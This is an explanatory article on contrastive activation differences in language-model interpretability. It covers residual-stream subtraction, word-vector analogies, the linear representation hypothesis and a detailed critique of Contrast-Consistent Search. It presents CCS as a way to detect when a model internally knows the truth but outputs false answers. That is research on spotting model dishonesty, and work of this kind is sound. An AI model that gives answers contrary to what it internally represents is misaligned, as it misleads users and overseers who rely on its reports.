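# Contrastive activation differences as a tool for interpreting neural networks

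## What a contrastive activation difference is

A contrastive activation difference is the vector obtained by subtracting a neural network's internal state on one input from its internal state on a closely matched input. The two states can also come from two networks given the same input. Interpretability researchers use these differences to find the part of an internal state that is associated with a particular property, such as whether a sentence is true, whether its tone is friendly, or whether a chatbot is about to refuse a request. The subtraction takes one line of code. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing which states to compare and in knowing how well the result generalizes to other inputs.

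### Activations and the residual stream

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the token that comes next. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. The model starts by looking up a vector for each token, a list of numbers that does not yet depend on the surrounding text. Each layer then does two things. Its attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text, and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the vector already there, so every token position has a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it as

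$$h_\ell(x) = h_0(x) + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\text{Attn}_k(x) + \text{MLP}_k(x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the input, $h_0$ the looked-up vector, and the sum runs over everything that the layers up to $\ell$ have added. An activation is the value of this vector at one layer and one token position. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an output matrix, which gives a score for every token in its vocabulary.

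Researchers interpret activations by looking for directions, that is, vectors considered without their length, which may involve all the coordinates at once. Early work on neural networks tried to interpret single neurons instead, with poor results. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) recounts that one neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of thing. There is even less reason to look at single entries in the residual stream, because no operation there singles out the coordinate axes. Subtracting activations is one of the simplest ways to get a candidate direction.

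### Pairs, classes and models

Take two inputs, $x^+$ and $x^-$, that differ in one chosen respect. The pair difference at layer $\ell$ is

$$d_\ell = h_\ell(x^+) - h_\ell(x^-)$$

In *Contrastive Projection*, Tuomi (2026) compares activations at the final word of the prompts "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was". The residual stream is the sum of what each component adds, so the difference between the two runs is the sum of the differences in each component's contribution. Both prompts have the same token, "was", at the same position, so the embedding terms $h_0$ cancel exactly. Any remaining difference at "was" comes from the context, through attention.

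The mean difference compares two classes of input, $A$ and $B$, instead of two single inputs:

$$m_\ell = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h_\ell(x)$$

$A$ might hold requests that a chatbot refuses and $B$ requests that it answers. If the two classes consist of matched pairs, the mean difference is the average of the pair differences. The formula also works for any two unmatched sets of text, which is convenient but risky, since unmatched sets usually differ in many ways.

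The model difference keeps the input fixed and changes the network:

$$\delta_\ell(x) = h_\ell^{\text{after}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{before}}(x)$$

Here "before" and "after" refer to two versions of one model, such as the versions before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data. Subtracting their activations makes sense only if the two networks' coordinates correspond. Two networks trained from different random starts may compute the same thing in unrelated coordinates, because the axes of a residual stream can be rotated without changing the computation if the surrounding weights are adjusted to match. A fine-tuned model inherits the original model's coordinates, but the match may still be imperfect because, as Barez and colleagues point out, fine-tuning can rotate the directions that represent some features.

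### What cancels and what stays

A toy example with three numbers per activation shows what the subtraction does. Let the first number stand for whatever the model computes on almost any prompt of this form, the second for food as against animals, and the third for a capital letter at the start. Suppose the activations are

- "The hot dog was": (20, 3, 2)
- "The cold dog was": (20, −1, 2)

The two vectors are almost parallel (the cosine of the angle between them is 0.98), because the 20 dominates both. Their difference is (0, 4, 0), which reflects only food. If the second prompt is instead written in lower case, "the cold dog was", and its activation is (20, −1, −1), the difference becomes (0, 4, 3), which has length 5. The 3 comes from the change in case and has nothing to do with food. Subtraction keeps both the intended and the unintended contrast. An unintended property that differs between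 the two sides is called a confound.

Real activations behave similarly. In Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, Tuomi found that the food contrast vector at layer 20 had a length of about 68. Changing only "The" to "the" gave a vector of length about 40.

Averaging over many pairs reduces disturbances that vary at random from pair to pair. If another pair gives (0, 4, −3), the mean of the two is (0, 4, 0) again, and in general such disturbances shrink with the square root of the number of pairs. Averaging does not remove a disturbance that points the same way in every pair. If every text in class $A$ starts with a capital and no text in class $B$ does, a million examples will still give (0, 4, 3). *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that even where a model represents a concept as a direction, the direction recovered from a finite set of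 contrasts may contain other factors that co-occur with the concept in the data.

The subtraction also discards information that may be useful. Food coordinates of 3 and −1 give the same difference, 4, as coordinates of 103 and 99. A difference of zero can mean that neither text concerns food, or that both concern it equally.

How large the shared part is in practice comes out in a small experiment by ojorgensen (2023), in *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*. The model was GPT-2 XL, an older and fairly small language model. ojorgensen averaged its activations at layer 29 of 48 over a set of fantasy stories, and likewise for science fiction and for sports, then multiplied each average by the output matrix to see which tokens it favoured (a readout called the logit lens). The top seven tokens were the same for all three genres: "unthinkable", "enormous",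 "massive" and so on. After subtracting the average activation over general text, the fantasy vector gave "Elven", "enchantment" and "magical", and the science fiction vector gave "cosmic" and "interstellar". The sports vector still gave poor results, such as "swirling" and "clenched". ojorgensen suggests that an activation for sports stories is roughly a sum,

$$x_{\text{sports}} = \text{sports} + \text{stories} + \text{centre}$$

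where "centre" is the large mean that all activations share. Subtracting the centre leaves the story part behind. Subtracting the average over stories of mixed genres removes both, and the top tokens then included "applause", "spectators", "scoreboard" and "Wembley". The evidence is anecdotal, as ojorgensen says, but it shows how much the choice of the second term matters: the same sports activations gave three quite different readings.

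### Word vectors

The idea is older than transformers. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, studied word embeddings, in which each word has one fixed vector regardless of context. They took theirs from the input weights of a recurrent neural network, an earlier design that reads text one word at a time. Pairs of words in the same relation turned out to have roughly the same difference: apple minus apples was close to car minus cars. This makes it possible to answer analogy questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" by computing

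$$y = x_b - x_a + x_c$$

and picking the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to $y$. King minus man plus woman lands near queen. On 8,000 questions about grammatical forms (good is to better as rough is to what?), their best vectors answered 39.6% correctly, where guessing would get a small fraction of a percent. The regularity soon became a design target. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), a companion paper, set out new architectures meant to preserve it.

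These results are weaker than the king and queen example makes them look. Analogy programs usually forbid the three words of the question as answers. Linzen (2016) lifted this ban in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* and found that the nearest word to $y$ was $c$ in 93% of cases, so the offset was usually too small to bring $y$ closer to another word. For plurals, ignoring the offset and taking the nearest neighbour of $c$ scored 70%, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it scored 45%. Adding the offset as intended beat these baselines in every category, so the offsets do carry some information about the relation, but often less than the headline accuracy suggests. The ban also affects a famous example of bias. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (2019) points out that the original code could not have completed "man is to doctor as woman is to" with "doctor".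 Without the ban, the standard formulas return "doctor".

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) is the closest ancestor of the later work on activations. They wanted a single direction for gender in a 300-dimensional word embedding built from Google News text. Ideally, one pair of words would be enough. If grandmother were "wise" plus "gal", and grandfather "wise" plus "guy", subtracting one from the other would cancel "wise" and leave only gender. The differences between actual pairs are not parallel, because each pair carries its own associations, some words have extra senses (one can grandfather a regulation, but not grandmother it), and word counts are noisy.

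So they took ten pairs of words, including she and he, daughter and son, and Mary and John, and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They centred each pair on its midpoint, which put its two words at plus and minus half their difference. A direction shared by all the pairs then has large variance. PCA can find it without labels for which word in each pair is female, but for the same reason it doesn't identify which end of the axis is female. One component explained most of the variance, far more than the top component of ten random vectors did.

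Ten hand-picked vectors in a space of 300 dimensions are a very small sample, however. The result shows that these ten pairs largely agree with each other. It is much weaker evidence that the embedding holds gender in one direction, and Bolukbasi and colleagues themselves allow that the gender subspace could have more dimensions. They then removed the direction from words that ought to be neutral, such as occupations, by subtracting each word's component along it:

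$$w' = w - (w \cdot g)\,g$$

where $g$ is the gender direction scaled to length 1; they then rescaled the result to length 1. The same subtraction applied to the activations of a running model is now called ablation, and it serves as a test: if the model's behaviour stays the same without the component, the behaviour did not depend on it.

In a transformer, the activation at the word "was" depends on everything before it, so one can contrast whole sentences, instructions or conversations, not just pairs of words.

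### The assumption that concepts are directions

Most uses of these differences rest on the linear representation hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to a direction $\phi$ in activation space, that the projection $\phi \cdot h$ measures how strongly the concept is present, and that adding $\phi$ to an activation changes the model's behaviour accordingly. The weak version is that this is true of some concepts, and the strong version is that it is true of every concept and that an activation is approximately a weighted sum of such directions.

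Computing a pair difference doesn't require the hypothesis, since the result describes how activations differ between two inputs, whatever the geometry. Someone relies on the hypothesis when they take the difference from one set of inputs and expect it to mean the same thing on others.

Days of the week are the standard counterexample to the strong version. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days in a circle, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for arithmetic with days. No single difference can represent "the next day". The seven steps from each day to the next lead back to the starting point, so their vectors must add up to zero, and seven copies of one non-zero vector cannot do that. This is true whether or not the days form a circle, which *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes. That paper took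 tens of thousands of web excerpts that end in a weekday and swapped in each of the other days, to test whether activations that fall between two days lie further round the ring or have merely been shifted by the context.

The weak version has a different defect, which Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) set out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*: no counterexample can refute it, since one can always reply that the concept in question was not among the "some". They propose to state the claim for one model, one layer, one feature and one set of data at a time. A feature then counts as linearly represented if some linear map reads it off the activations with an average error below a fixed tolerance:

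$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,\text{loss}(W h_\ell(x) + b,\; y(x))\,\big] \le \varepsilon$$

Here $y(x)$ is the true value of the feature, and $W$ and $b$ are the parameters we fit. A probe is a simple classifier of this kind, trained to predict a property from activations.

Whether a feature appears linear depends heavily on how it is defined. In a small transformer trained on moves of the board game Othello, linear probes for black against white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" against "yours" reached 99%. Someone who built contrasts around colour might have wrongly concluded that the network had no linear representation of the board. Linearity also depends on the training data. In the models that the survey covers, relations between things that often occur together in the training text, such as a country and its capital, tend to be linear, while rarer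 ones, such as a company and its chief executive, tend not to be.

Lee and colleagues also separate two claims that are easy to run together: that one can read a feature off the activations, and that the model uses it. A probe bears only on reading. To test use one has to intervene, either by ablation or by steering, which means adding a multiple of a vector to the activations while the model runs,

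$$\tilde h_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v$$

and watching how the output changes. The vector $v$ is very often a pair difference or a mean difference.

Models also seem to store more features than they have dimensions, an idea known as superposition. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles, so a difference along one will overlap with others. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to deal with this. An SAE is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them, so researchers can check which entries a contrast has changed.

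*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version of the hypothesis "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but finds ample evidence that directions approximate some concepts well over a useful range. That seems a fair reading, and it means that each proposed direction needs its own test.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses contrastive differences to look for the direction that separates statements a model represents as true from those it represents as false, without any labelled examples. Critics showed that it instead picks up whatever feature is most prominent in the pairs. The problem lies in how CCS searches the differences, which can still be used for other purposes.

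## How CCS works and how much the contrast pairs contribute

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed CCS in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* because training can teach a language model to give false answers. A model trained to imitate human text can learn human mistakes, and one trained to write answers that people rate highly can learn errors that the raters don't notice. In both cases, the model may still compute internally whether a statement is true, since this is useful for many tasks. An ordinary probe could look for this, but it needs training statements labelled true or false. People can't label answers they can't check, and a probe trained on human labels may learn to predict what a person would say. Burns and colleagues therefore wanted a method that uses neither labels nor the model's own answers.

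### The procedure

Instead of labels, CCS uses the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. It starts with a set of yes/no questions, each written out with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two is true, but CCS doesn't require knowing which. The language model processes both versions, and CCS takes the activations at the last token, $h_i^+$ for "Yes" and $h_i^-$ for "No".

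These activations differ because one text is true and the other false, but also because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To get rid of the effect of the ending, CCS subtracts from each side its own average over all the questions:

$$\tilde h_i^+ = h_i^+ - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde h_i^- = h_i^- - \mu^-$$

It is easiest to see what this does by looking at the pair differences. Suppose that $h_i^+ - h_i^- = a + s_i t$, where $a$ is the effect of ending in "Yes" instead of "No", $t$ is the effect of being true instead of false, and $s_i$ is $+1$ if the correct answer is yes and $-1$ if it is no. After normalisation the difference is

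$$\tilde h_i^+ - \tilde h_i^- = (s_i - \bar s)\,t$$

where $\bar s$ is the average of the $s_i$. The ending has gone. If half the correct answers are yes, $\bar s$ is zero and the truth term survives intact. If all of them are yes, the subtraction removes truth as well. Burns and colleagues balanced the answers in their datasets, a step that itself takes labels.

Next comes a linear probe that gives every statement a score between 0 and 1,

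$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot \tilde h(x) + b)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into that range. CCS chooses $\theta$ and $b$ to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over the pairs:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2$$

Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 are consistent and fairly confident, for a total loss of 0.01. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 are just as consistent but don't favour either answer, so the confidence loss is 0.25. Scores of 0 and 0 have no confidence loss, but they imply that both answers are false, so the consistency loss is 1. Burns and colleagues left the language model unchanged and optimised only the probe, starting from ten random points and keeping the result with the lowest loss.

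To answer a question, CCS averages $p(x_i^+)$ and $1 - p(x_i^-)$ and checks whether the result is above 0.5. However, the loss doesn't determine whether a high score means true or false. Reversing the signs of $\theta$ and $b$ turns every score $p$ into $1-p$, and both losses stay the same for a consistent pair. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues scored both versions against the test labels and reported the better accuracy, which therefore cannot fall below 50%. They also describe a way to settle the sign without labels. If the probe puts statements A and B in different groups, exactly one of them is true, so "A and B" is false, and the group the probe puts it in is the false one. This works only if the model can evaluate such combined statements.

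Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, noticed that the rule for answering simplifies a good deal. The average is above 0.5 exactly when $p(x_i^+) > p(x_i^-)$, and since the sigmoid always increases, this is the same as

$$\theta \cdot (\tilde h_i^+ - \tilde h_i^-) > 0$$

The constant $b$ cancels, so a trained CCS probe is just a direction, and it answers each question according to which way the pair difference points along that direction. This does not require any plane in activation space to separate true statements from false ones. Fry and colleagues also advise against reading the scores as probabilities. In UnifiedQA, a model trained specifically to answer questions, the part of the network that reads the input gave confident scores on one dataset of yes/no questions, but their accuracy was 52%. The part that writes the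 answer gave scores much closer to 0.5, and their accuracy was 98%.

### What Burns and colleagues found

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, which included film reviews, news topics, short stories and common-sense questions. The averages here leave out T0, because its training data included nine of the ten datasets. CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after an adjustment that made each answer come out half the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. CCS's accuracy also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for direct questions. CCS was least accurate on GPT-J, the only one of the six models built like today's chatbots, where it scored 61.7%.

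Several further tests suggest that CCS was not just reading off the answer the model was about to give. In one, Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd answers before each question, for example that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since the absurd answers mostly did not affect the other models, and correct answers had much the same effect as absurd ones. UnifiedQA's accuracy may have dropped simply because the prompt was unusual. A test on DeBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words, gives cleaner evidence. The label was in the middle of the prompt and no word was missing, so the model's output at the last token should contain little information about the answer. A readout of that output was right 72% of the time, while CCS was right 94%.

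The probes also transferred between tasks. Probes trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other datasets, so the direction can't be an accident of one dataset's labels. The direction could still represent something other than truth that the tasks share, and critics later proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS loss.

### Replacing the loss

Burns and colleagues also tried two methods that use the same normalised pair differences but drop the CCS loss. One is PCA, as Bolukbasi and colleagues had used it on pairs of gendered words: take the top component of the pair differences, and answer each question by the sign of its difference along it. The other, called bimodal salience search, looks for a direction along which the differences fall into two tight groups. With $c = \theta \cdot (\tilde h^+ - \tilde h^-)$, it minimises the spread within the groups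 relative to the total spread:

$$\frac{\text{Var}(c \mid c < 0) + \text{Var}(c \mid c \ge 0)}{\text{Var}(c)}$$

| Method | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model, adjusted | 67.2 | 6.1 |
| PCA on pair differences | 70.1 | 4.1 |
| Bimodal search on pair differences | 70.2 | 3.7 |
| CCS | 71.2 | 3.2 |
| Probe trained with labels | 83.7 | 2.4 |

An earlier version of the paper reported 69.2% for PCA and 69.8% for the bimodal search. With either set of figures, using the CCS loss improves on a standard method applied to the same pairs by one or two percentage points.

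A short calculation makes this unsurprising. Write $u = \theta \cdot \tilde h^+$ and $v = \theta \cdot \tilde h^-$ for the positions of the two answers along a direction $\theta$ of length 1. PCA picks the $\theta$ for which $u - v$ has the largest variance. Normalisation has given $u$ and $v$ an average of zero, so

$$\text{Var}(u - v) = \mathbb{E}[(u-v)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[u^2] + \mathbb{E}[v^2]}_{\text{confidence}} \; \underbrace{-\, 2\,\mathbb{E}[uv]}_{\text{consistency}}$$

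The first two terms are large when both answers lie far from zero, which the confidence loss rewards. The last term is large when the two answers lie on opposite sides of zero, which the consistency loss rewards. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) credits this decomposition to Nora Belrose and colleagues. PCA has no built-in logical constraints, but on normalised pairs it optimises nearly the same thing as CCS.

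The match is not exact, because PCA can rank a direction with higher variance above one where the contrast has a more consistent effect. Suppose that along one direction $u$ and $v$ are exact opposites, each with variance 4. The variance of their difference is $4 + 4 + 8 = 16$. Along another direction they are uncorrelated, each with variance 9, and the variance of their difference is $9 + 9 = 18$. PCA ranks the second direction higher, although the contrast has no consistent effect along it.

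Fry and colleagues looked into how much the exact objective matters. Let $\sigma_d^2$ be the mean square of $u - v$ and $\sigma_m^2$ the mean square of $u + v$, which is small when the two answers are opposite. They minimised

$$L = -(1 - \lambda)\,\sigma_d^2 + \lambda\,\sigma_m^2$$

where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives PCA on the pair differences. Values close to 1 give directions much like those of CCS, with an average cosine similarity of 0.63. Two runs of CCS itself from different starting points had an average of 0.78.

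Across five datasets and three models, CCS averaged 71.1% and PCA 73.1%. The new loss reached 75.6%, though Fry and colleagues used labels to choose $\lambda$. They conclude that the paired data drives the success of CCS and that several losses can work. Despite their similar averages, CCS and PCA found directions with a cosine similarity of only 0.17, and their accuracy sometimes differed widely. On the yes/no questions mentioned above, PCA scored 78% on the activations where CCS scored 52%. On Amazon reviews, with activations from the answer-writing part of the same model, CCS scored 94% and PCA 77%.

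The statements in each pair have to differ in the intended way. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, applied CCS to harmful statements and their negations in 16 models. When they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" as a control, their measures of how consistently a model separates harmful from safe statements got worse in the models that had separated them well. This suggests that the probes relied on the meaning of the negation and not merely on an extra token.

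### Random and orthogonal probes

If CCS's accuracy comes mostly from the contrast pairs, even a poorly chosen direction should yield some correct answers. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tested this using untrained CCS probes with random initial values. The experiments used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy. On some easy datasets, the random probes averaged about 75% accuracy.

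Random directions can average above 50% because the better of the two signs is chosen for each one. A random direction and its opposite are equally likely, so without that choice the average would be exactly 50%. With it, even a slight overlap with the relevant direction raises the score. A score of 75% still means that the answer accounts for much of the variation in the pair differences. Roger recommends comparing CCS with random probes instead of with guessing.

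Burns replied in the comments that the improvement over random probes was still large, since going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the errors to a fifth. He also doubted that random probes would do so well for most models and datasets. Results from Fry and colleagues support this doubt, as their random probes averaged 64%, and only 56% on GPT-Neo. In their averages, CCS trained on unlabelled pairs scored about 7 points higher than random probes, and a probe trained with labels scored another 16 points higher.

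Roger next tested whether CCS finds the only good direction by training 20 probes in sequence, each with a direction constrained to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over the series, and the drop was especially small on UnifiedQA. Removing the first CCS direction from UnifiedQA's activations lowered the accuracy of newly trained CCS probes from 92% to 91%.

A model can have 20 orthogonal probes that separate true statements from false ones without having 20 separate features that resemble truth. An example from the discussion under Roger's post shows how. Put all true statements at the point $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ in a 20-dimensional space and all false ones at $(-1, -1, \dots, -1)$. Each coordinate then separates them perfectly, which gives 20 orthogonal probes with perfect accuracy, although the data vary along a single line. Burns similarly explained that many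 planes can separate two well-separated clusters in a space of many dimensions. He wrote that he had never claimed the CCS direction was unique and was interested in whether the 20 probes would ever give different answers, which Roger's measurements don't settle.

Roger also found that the loss on test data was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a probe that gives every statement a score of 0.4. The trained probes often rated both answers to a question true, or both false. They still answered correctly most of the time, because the chosen answer depends only on the sign of the difference between the two scores. On GPT-J, appending a phrase such as "That's right!" made CCS much worse at the last layer, but had less effect eight layers earlier. Late layers seem to keep mainly the information used to predict the next token, so activations from the middle of the network are better for finding more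 general properties.

### What ablation says about the mean difference

In the last of these experiments, Roger used labels to compute the mean difference in activations between true and false statements, then removed that direction from the activations. The accuracy of both CCS and probes trained with labels fell to about 50%, whereas removing the CCS direction had lowered accuracy by one point.

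Most of this result follows from a theorem, so it is little evidence that the method has found the model's truth direction. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, proves that all the classes have the same mean if and only if no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any loss function that is convex in the prediction. Equal means rule out a better linear predictor because, for a convex loss, replacing every data point with the mean of its class never raises a linear predictor's expected loss. If the class means are equal, all the points are then identical, and no predictor can do better than a constant. Removing the mean difference $m$ makes the means equal, because they differed by exactly $m$.

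The same would happen with any labels. Someone could sort the questions by whether they contain an even number of letters, remove the mean difference, and find that linear probes for that property did no better than a constant guess on the same data. The drop to 50% therefore doesn't show that the model represents truth along one direction, or that it represents truth at all. A commenter under Roger's post suspected that the result might be a fact about linear algebra. Information in a non-linear form can also survive the removal. The theorem doesn't strictly cover accuracy, either. Roger notes that a few outliers can shift a mean so far that a classifier still beats 50% after the ablation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal means don't rule out a linear score that ranks the classes better than chance.

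The result does give the plain mean difference, $m$, a special status. The research group EleutherAI proves that the weight vector of every linear probe that beats a constant guess has a positive inner product with $m$. Otherwise the probe's average score would be no higher for true statements than for false ones. In the example with 20 coordinates, $m$ is $(2, 2, \dots, 2)$, and each of the 20 perfect probes has a cosine similarity of only 0.22 with it. Removing $m$ leaves nothing that a linear probe can use, while removing one coordinate leaves the other 19 intact. Training doesn't push a probe towards $m$, because any one of the coordinates is enough to separate the classes. According to Roger, probes trained with labels leave information behind in the same way as CCS.

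So for ablation, the mean difference is a better choice than a probe, whether or not the probe was trained with labels. But the mean difference needs labels, which CCS was meant to do without. Burns suggested combining them by using CCS to sort the statements into two groups, then taking the mean difference between the groups. He also read Roger's ablation as a sign that there is functionally one truth-like feature, but given the theorem, the ablation doesn't justify that conclusion.

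### CCS as an eigenvalue problem

Schouten and Bloem investigated why CCS needs both terms of its loss by training probes on layer 16 of Llama-2-7b with one term left out. On the five datasets where CCS did well, average accuracies were between 81% and 100% with the confidence loss alone, and between 60% and 70% with the consistency loss alone. The confidence loss is supposed to prevent the probe from giving both statements in a pair a score of 0.5. When Schouten and Bloem blocked that solution by other means, such as fixing the length of $\theta$, the consistency loss alone still did poorly.

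The reason is that consistency comes cheap along a direction in which the activations hardly vary. There $u$ and $v$ are both close to zero, so their sum is too. The confidence loss steers the probe away from such directions, but it does so by favouring high variance of any kind, whether or not the variance has to do with the contrast. Schouten and Bloem argue that the sum $u + v$ should be small relative to $u$ and $v$ themselves, a property they call relative contrast consistency. One way to express this is to take the variance of the pair differences and subtract the variance that the activations already had:

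$$\max_{|\theta| = 1} \; \mathbb{E}[(u - v)^2] - \mathbb{E}[u^2] - \mathbb{E}[v^2] \;=\; \max_{|\theta| = 1} \, -2\,\mathbb{E}[uv]$$

This is the PCA objective with its confidence terms removed. In the earlier example, the consistent direction now scores 8 and the inconsistent one 0. The solution is the top eigenvector of the matrix

$$M = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde h^+ (\tilde h^-)^\top + \tilde h^- (\tilde h^+)^\top\big]$$

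that is, the vector $\theta$ with the largest $\lambda$ for which $M\theta = \lambda\theta$ (here $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue, not the weight in Fry and colleagues' loss). A computer can find it directly, without gradient descent or random starting points. A variant divides by the variance of the activations instead of subtracting it, and performs similarly.

The eigenvector matches the CCS probe almost exactly when CCS reliably finds a good one. If CCS's result depends on its starting point, the eigenvector's accuracy tends to fall within the range of CCS's scores. For example, on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, CCS scored from 49% to 90% over 30 runs, and the eigenvector scored 82%.

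PCA is a partial exception to the claim that any reasonable method will do. With activations from the token that holds the answer, it mostly did about as well as the eigenvector. With activations from the full stop after that token, PCA fell to 51% on statements about which country a city is in, 53% on Amazon reviews and 56% on comparisons between numbers, while the eigenvector scored 99%, 93% and 93%. The pair differences still contained the answer, but in a smaller component. The second principal component reached 97% on the cities, and the fourth reached 94% on the number comparisons. The pairs therefore supply the information, but when something else varies more than the answer does, whether a method finds the answer depends on its objective.

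If the pairs isolate a single property, one eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest, as it is for the Amazon reviews. On the datasets where CCS was erratic, the eigenvalues were closer in size. COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, had two eigenvalues that stood out, and every method's main direction scored close to chance. Schouten and Bloem read the examples furthest out along the first eigenvector and found that it tracked whether an answer was pleasant or unpleasant. For instance, after "The host served dinner to his guests", it separated "His guests went hungry" from "His guests were gracious". The second eigenvector was 70% accurate, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS runs.

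## Why searching contrast pairs without labels does not identify knowledge

Burns and colleagues expected logical consistency to single out truth because they thought few other features of a text would flip when its answer flipped. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this reasoning fails for the CCS loss. They also showed experimentally that CCS, PCA and clustering often find a feature other than the correct answer.

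### Two theorems

Take any rule $h$ that assigns 0 or 1 to each question $q_i$. The rule could be "the correct answer is yes", "the question mentions an animal", or a list of coin flips. Theorem 1 states that some probe has the lowest possible CCS loss and answers every question according to $h$. The proof is to write that probe down. Let

$$p(x_i^+) = h(q_i), \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$$

Then

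$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[h(q_i) - (1 - (1 - h(q_i)))\big]^2 = 0$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{h(q_i),\, 1 - h(q_i)\}^2 = 0$$

The second line is zero because either $h(q_i)$ or $1 - h(q_i)$ is 0. Neither loss can be negative, so this probe is optimal. Its answer to question $i$ is the average of $p(x_i^+)$ and $1 - p(x_i^-)$, which is $h(q_i)$.

For example, let $h$ be 1 if a question starts with "Is" and 0 if it starts with "Are". The probe then gives a score of 1 to "Are cats mammals? No" and "Is Paris in Spain? Yes", and 0 to the opposite answers. These scores are perfectly consistent and confident, but they are wrong for both questions.

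Theorem 2 extends this to imperfect probes. For any probe and any rule, we can construct a new probe by replacing both scores $p$ with $1 - p$ wherever the original probe's answer differs from the rule. The new probe follows the rule and has exactly the same loss. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the consistency loss is 0.01 both times. The theorem requires a small correction to the original confidence loss, which rewards scores near 0 but not near 1. Farquhar and colleagues take the minimum over both scores and their complements, which makes the confidence loss in this example 0.01 before and after the change.

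The theorems don't show that a linear probe can express such a classifier, or that training would find it. CCS probes are linear, so they can't implement every rule, but this restriction may exclude very little on the training data. Schouten and Bloem point out that probing datasets often contain fewer examples than the activations have dimensions. With 1,000 pairs and 5,120 dimensions, a linear probe can usually fit almost any labelling of the pairs. Probes fitted to most of those labellings would not generalise to new questions, whereas CCS probes often do. The theorems therefore remove the logical argument for CCS, but the feature it finds in practice depends on the model, the prompts and the training procedure.

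### Low loss without accuracy

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found probes that look much like those in Theorem 1. They used Meta's LLaMA 30B and simple factual sentences paired with their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Across a variety of settings, the probes consistently reached a low loss, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At the fourth-last layer, for instance, the loss was 0.003 and the accuracy 56.8%.

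Most of the probes had learned to detect negation. At that same layer, the average score was 0.99 for sentences without "not" and 0.01 for sentences with it, even though Levinstein and Herrmann had normalised the activations to prevent this. However, these probes had a hidden layer of 100 neurons. Subtracting the averages removes only the information a linear probe can use, and a small neural network can still detect negation from what remains. After this subtraction, a linear probe's average score before the sigmoid must be the same for both kinds of sentence, so it could hardly have produced this gap. The experiment shows that a probe can have a low loss and near-chance accuracy, but it is weaker evidence about the linear probes that most people use.

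### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues used linear probes on DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, T5-11B, and a version of T5-11B fine-tuned to follow instructions. They compared CCS with PCA on the pair differences and with k-means, which sorts the pair differences into two clusters. They ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported all the results, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss.

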